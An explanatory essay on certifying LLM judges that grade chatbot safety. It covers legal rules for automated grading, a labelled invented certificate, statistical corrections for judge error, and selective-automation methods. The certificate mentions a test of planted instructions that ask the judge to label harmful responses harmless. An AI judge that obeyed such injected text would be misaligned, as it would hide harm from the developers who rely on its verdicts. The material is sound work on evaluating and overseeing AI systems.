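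Supporting a grade with quotations carries over only partly to judging whether a response is harmful. A judge can quote the passage that makes a response harmful, but it has nothing to quote when it calls a response harmless. Nagl notes the same problem when an exam script omits something, and adds that a genuine quotation can still be taken out of context, as when a student states a rule only to reject it.

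Few of these safeguards reject a judge outright. A failed quotation check or a contradictory answer sends the script to the examiner, and the shares of variation from runs and rubrics "must be small", but there is no numerical limit. The safeguards have also not been tested together. No study has checked whether a grader of legal answers credits alternative solutions, or whether examiners notice when a judge is confidently wrong. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items for accuracy to match human grading. Nagl therefore supports using such judges for practice feedback, for benchmarks of legal AI, and as assistants to the examiner when a grade counts.

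### What the law requires

The law requires some of the safeguards. In Germany, examiners must personally read and assess each script. European data protection law restricts decisions based only on automated processing, and the EU's highest court has held that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must document and log how these systems work, declare their accuracy and make them robust against manipulation. Institutions that use them must give a competent person the authority to override them. According to Nagl, legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

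These exam-grading rules protect people who sit exams. They don't apply to a judge that labels a chatbot's responses, even when its verdicts help decide whether millions of people get to use the chatbot, because the judge doesn't evaluate anyone's learning. None of the four proposals for LLM judges names an outside body that would certify one. In each, the team or institution that wants to use the judge also runs the tests and decides what the results permit. A certificate would therefore be a statement by that team or institution about its own judge, and its value would depend on how much of the evidence others can check.

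### Whether to set a standard now

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before anyone had properly examined their validity, and they call for robust standards of evaluation. It is hard to dispute that adoption came first. But their doubts about human ratings also apply to the human graders who would do the work until those standards exist. Without an imperfect judge, a developer with 10,000 transcripts may realistically have to leave most of them unread. It seems reasonable to keep using judges for research but require evidence of validity before anyone uses a verdict to support a claim about safety.

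Others would use judges only for screening or assistance, as Nagl would for graded exams. This protects against false alarms, because a person checks each flag, but not against misses. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain a behaviour, the earlier judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would flag 590 for people to read. The five it missed would be among the 9,410 that nobody reads, and a random check of 1,000 of those would more likely than not find none. Nagl avoids this problem by having the examiner read every script, which gives up most of the saving. A developer who uses a judge as a filter needs to know its miss rate just as much as one who trusts its verdicts, and the practical way to measure it is to test the judge on known cases.

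A third group distrusts fixed thresholds. Zhu objects to the 0.7 minimum for reliability because the coefficient depends on the test bank. The ETS experiment also showed that the PRMSE a program needs depends on how much its score counts. Both points are sound, but without thresholds, a developer who sees the results first can always find a reason why they are good enough. Usami and colleagues had to report 0.745 as a miss because they had fixed 0.75 beforehand.

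These positions can mostly be reconciled, because the objections apply mainly to using one cutoff for every judge, or a cutoff on a statistic that depends on the item bank. A developer can instead set limits on the judge's error rates for a specific use before the test. If the behaviour is rare, for example, the limit on false alarms has to be very low.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is invented. It covers a judge that labels a chatbot's responses harmful or harmless. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

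| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Estimating, before release, how often the chatbot gives harmful responses to single requests in English about violence or fraud |
| Not approved for | Requests about self-harm; blocking individual responses; longer conversations; supplying rewards in training |
| Configuration | Open-weight model, identified by the hash of its files; published prompt and rubric; temperature 1; reasoning on; one verdict per response; a second attempt if the script finds no label, then a human label |
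| Test bank | 3,300 unpublished responses, each to a different request: 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless in each of three categories |
| Gold labels | Two experts working separately (kappa 0.82), with a third to settle disagreements |
| Limits, fixed before the test | In each category, the whole interval must lie above 85% for harmful responses caught and below 1% for harmless responses flagged |
| Violence: passed | Caught 97 of 100 (92% to 99%); flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless responses (0.1% to 0.7%) |
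| Fraud: passed | Caught 95 of 100 (89% to 98%); flagged 3 of 1,000 harmless responses (0.1% to 0.9%) |
| Self-harm: failed | Caught 84 of 100 (76% to 90%); flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless responses (0.1% to 0.7%) |
| Unreadable outputs | 2 of 3,300 after the second attempt, counted as errors |
| Reruns | Two runs gave the same verdict on 98.9% of the bank |
| Wordings covered | The published prompt only. It flagged 8.6% of the bank; ten paraphrases flagged between 8.1% and 9.0% |
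| Planted instructions | 50 harmful responses with an added request to label them harmless: no verdict changed |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if any part of the configuration changes, the bank leaks, or the requests move to new subjects |
| Issued by | The developer's evaluation team; outside experts set the gold labels |

The limits apply to each category because a good overall result can hide a weak category. Over the whole bank, this judge caught 276 of 300 harmful responses, or 92%, with an interval of 88% to 95%. It would have passed a limit on the overall rate, and the developer would then have used it on self-harm, where it misses about one harmful response in six. Under the certificate, people judge the self-harm responses instead.

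Most of the work is producing the gold labels. Two experts each label 3,300 responses, which takes 220 hours in total at two minutes per label. The harmless responses account for 200 of those hours, because many are needed to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1%. As long as the bank stays secret, the developer can reuse it to test the next judge.

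## Certifying decisions and error rates instead of the judge

The judge in the specimen certificate failed on self-harm because it caught only 84 of 100 harmful responses. A developer who wants to estimate a rate, and won't act on any single verdict, could object that this is good enough. If the judge catches 84% of harmful responses and almost never flags a harmless one, the developer can allow for the 16% it misses. Several research groups reason this way. They bound the error of the figure or decision that someone reaches with the judge, and leave open how good the judge itself is.

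### Correcting a measured rate

The responses a judge flags include harmful ones that it caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every response were harmless. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the way the judge's errors shrink differences between rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for LLM judges and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

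The earlier judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 5.9% of transcripts when 1% contained the behaviour. The formula gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.90, which is the correct 1%.

That calculation treats the two error rates as known, but a developer has to estimate them from gold labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

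[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + x² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share of n responses, x is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless gold labels. For the same judge and 10,000 transcripts, the formula gives these margins:

| Gold labels used to measure the judge | Margin of error | 95% interval for the true rate |
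|---|---|---|
| None needed (error rates known exactly) | ±0.5 points | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 100 harmful, 100 harmless | ±4.7 points | 0% to 5.7% |
| 100 harmful, 1,000 harmless | ±1.6 points | 0% to 2.6% |
| 100 harmful, 10,000 harmless | ±0.7 points | 0.3% to 1.7% |

With 200 gold labels, the developer can't tell a rate of zero from a rate of 5%. Labelling more harmful responses would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where false alarms distort the measured rate far more than missed cases do when violations are rare.

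The judge may not be worth using here. If experts read 1,100 random transcripts and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be ±0.6 points, compared with ±1.6 in the table for the same number of labels. By Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity beats human reading only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited free verdicts. They tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

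A judge with very few false alarms does better. On violence and fraud together, the specimen judge caught 192 of 200 harmful responses and flagged 5 of 2,000 harmless ones. If it flagged 23 of 500 responses to such requests, correcting for its errors would change the rate only from 4.6% to 4.5%. The margin would be ±1.9 points, nearly all of it because the sample has only 500 responses.

At the other extreme, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and in that case no formula can put an upper limit on the true defect rate without human labels.

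Benchmarks have started to use the correction. *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian leanings in language models, reports corrected rates and resamples its labelled data so its intervals include uncertainty about the judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, keeps the raw rate as its main result and reports the corrected rate as a check. Publishing both seems wise because readers can then see how much the result depends on the correction.

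### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

A release decision usually depends on whether the rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the share the judge flagged would be improbably low if that were true.

Suppose the limit is 5%. The specimen judge would flag about 5.04% of responses from a chatbot exactly at that limit. Allowing for chance in the 500 responses and in the gold labels lowers the maximum passing share to about 3.4%, or 17 flagged responses. The chatbot with 23 flagged responses would not pass, even though its share of 4.6% is below 5%.

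The test treats each verdict as a random draw, so the judge needs no separate repeatability requirement. If the judge sometimes changes its verdict on the same item, its measured error rates already include the resulting errors. But the test takes the human labels as the truth, and according to the paper, any bias in them passes into the certificate.

### Error rates that differ between graded models

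Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid when the gold-labelled set contains a much larger share of harmful responses than the developer sees in use, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer could then measure the judge's two error rates once and reuse them for every model the judge grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

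| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. The judge was better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a number that small greatly magnifies any mismatch. Separate corrections removed most of the bias but made the interval too wide to use.

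PPI++ averages the human labels for each model's own answers, then adjusts that average by the difference between the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled answers and its average verdict on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, its verdicts get little weight. PPI++ put the correct model ahead, but its interval still did not contain the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between them, the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead of 8.9 points.

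Fiedler therefore wants reports to give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each graded model. For a safety report, some of the gold labels must then come from the chatbot under test, and the developer needs new ones when the chatbot changes substantially. The human labels must also be stable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a correction worked for measures such as task completion but not for measures on which annotators disagreed, because "the human target itself moves".

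### Estimating the grader's effect and the model's effect together

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposes to put the judge's errors and the research question into one statistical model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the framework through a fictional researcher called Florence and simulated data. Florence has 50 questions, each answered by model A and by model B. She and an LLM judge both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The simplest version of the framework is

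underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

where grader is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and model is +1 for A and −1 for B. Estimated cutpoints divide the underlying scale into the ten scores. The framework is Bayesian, so each β comes with a range of plausible values.

In Florence's data, the judge gave lower scores than she did, and A scored higher than B. Both intervals excluded zero, so she could choose A without first fixing the judge. If β₁ were −0.5 and β₂ were 0.4, for example, the judge would score every answer 1.0 lower than Florence on the underlying scale, but A would lead B by 0.8 with either grader.

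That conclusion fails if the judge is harsher on one of the models, as happened with Fiedler's biology questions. The framework can include a separate term for each pairing of grader and model. When Florence added a second judge, each judge seemed to favour the model from its own family, but the intervals overlapped, so she needed more data to be sure.

In another example, agreement between the graders was below zero, but it rose substantially after Florence removed each grader's average offset. Most of the disagreement was therefore a consistent difference in how harshly they graded, which she could not have learned from an agreement coefficient alone.

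The grader term plays the same role as severity in the many-facet Rasch model, so this alternative to psychometric testing is itself partly psychometric. The difference is that Dubois and colleagues use severity to adjust a comparison, and the judge does not have to pass a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the framework's main advantage is that researchers can adapt it to many questions about a judge's performance. The examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how large these effects are in real judges.

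### Letting the judge decide only some cases

A judge that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on the cases where it is most confident. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide work between a judge and people. The judge reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. If the estimate is below a threshold, the judge rejects the attempt without human review. People read all the others. The method looks for the threshold that rejects the most attempts while keeping the share of wrong rejections within a budget, such as 10%, with 95% confidence.

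Repeated attempts at the same task make this harder, because every agent tends to succeed at an easy task. One of the web collections has 512 attempts at 32 tasks, which carry about as much information as 39 independent attempts. With a 20% error budget, a method that ignores this clustering let the judge decide 98% of the attempts. When Gan and colleagues redrew the 32 tasks at random many times, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the redraws, more than the 5% the method allows. With a 10% budget, it did so in 6.9% of them.

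The researchers' method chooses the threshold by resampling whole tasks. The audit also resamples tasks, so it favours the new method, and in simulations with a known truth the researchers could not make the older method break its guarantee. Resampling tasks still seems safer, since it lost almost no coverage.

Gan and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters as the judge. With a 10% budget, it could decide 29.7% of the attempts at tool-use tasks and 58.5% of those on live websites. If a person takes six minutes to read each attempt, the judge saves about 59 hours per thousand website attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol could decide 70.4% of the website attempts, but neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 could decide any tool-use attempts within the budget. No judge could decide any attempts in a collection of code repairs within the budget, because success depended on hidden tests that the record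 did not contain. All these results come from a single training run.

The budget limits errors only among the cases that the judge decides, which gives limited protection. Only 16% of the 512 web attempts succeeded, so a rule that rejected every attempt without reading it would have a 16% error rate, within the 20% budget. The share of cases that a judge can decide therefore depends heavily on the test bank, as KR-20 does. Gan and colleagues predict this share closely from the failure rate and the untrained judge's ability to separate successes from failures.

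In safety work the same budget could be dangerous. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a judge that clears every transcript is wrong in only 1% of its decisions, so it meets a 10% budget while missing every harmful one. A developer should set the budget as a share of the harmful transcripts, such as letting the judge clear at most 5% of them. Checking that limit takes as many gold-labeled harmful transcripts as measuring sensitivity does. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for the verdicts a judge accepts. Its method sends uncertain cases to a second round of judging before abstaining. The paper leaves subjective grading to future work.

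### Choosing the best of several answers

Some developers have a model write several answers to a request and let a judge pick the one the user sees. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, using GPT-5 as the judge to score every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But its choices achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

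The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. On some prompts all four answers were poor, and both the judge and the reference scored them low, but this doesn't help to choose among the four. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

Adding deliberately bad answers to the comparison raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but did not change the judge's ability to choose among similar answers. Asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each separately, raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

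Landesberg concludes that a judge can have one of these properties without the others: good overall agreement, correct average scores, correct ranking within a prompt, and useful choices. Overall agreement may still be the right measure for comparing whole models. These distinctions support Messick's view that validity belongs to a particular use of a test, and they mean that a certificate for estimating rates gives very little evidence about whether the same judge can choose between answers.

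### Combining several weaker measures

Engineers who build dangerous systems often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, ask what such an argument could look like when no single measure of a judge is good enough. In their example, agents assess a patient's risks before surgery. One acts as the anaesthetist and others as specialists, and a judge compares the anaesthetist's assessment with each specialist's.

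The judge's overall score out of 100 gives 30% weight to covering the specialist's risks, 30% to critical items, 20% to correctness and 10% each to priorities and recommended actions. If the anaesthetist agent misses one critical item, its critical-items score can be at most 0.4. With full marks on everything else, the total could still reach 82, which counts as medium agreement. The design therefore caps the total at 69 whenever a critical item is missing, and sends the case to a person. A safety certificate for a judge could use a similar cap, so that good results on style or ordinary requests can't make up for missed cases of self-harm.

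Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error rates and that the judge's instructions told it to "penalise" inaccuracies without defining by how much. They want ordinary code to do the calculations, since a model's account of its arithmetic is poor evidence of what it did. The cap also depends on an agent identifying the problem. For example, high oxygen levels during surgery can cause fatal lung damage in a patient who once had the cancer drug bleomycin. If both the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agent miss the drug in the patient's record, their assessments agree and the score is high.

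The same limit applies to any combination of checks. Two judges that each miss 10% of harmful responses would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Since judges tend to share mistakes, a developer has to measure the combination's error rate on gold labels instead of multiplying the separate rates.

### What the two approaches need from each other

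Unlike rerun tests and wording studies, all the methods that bound an error need a reference to compare the judge with, usually human labels. But they can work with a harsh or inconsistent judge if its error rates are known.

But those rates have to be the same in use as they were in the test. Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and a provider's update lowers its specificity to 94%. If 1% of transcripts contain the behaviour, the judge now flags 6.9% of them, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 2.1%, about twice the true figure. Wording studies and anchor items can help a developer notice that the measured error rates no longer apply.

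Gold labels that measure the wrong thing are a deeper problem. Rodrigues's first judge counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as an error. If the gold labels had followed the same instruction, the correction would have precisely estimated the wrong quantity. An edit test could reveal this mistake, but no calculation on the labels could.

The judge of self-harm responses needs the same kind of scrutiny before anyone corrects for its 16 misses. Suppose all 16 were responses that encourage self-harm without giving instructions, and the judge misses every response of that kind. If half of a new chatbot's harmful responses are of that kind, the judge's sensitivity drops from 84% to 50%. The corrected estimate of a true rate of 2% would then be 1.2%, and its interval would not account for the drop in sensitivity. The developer would have to read the 16 missed responses to find out whether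 they were all of one kind.
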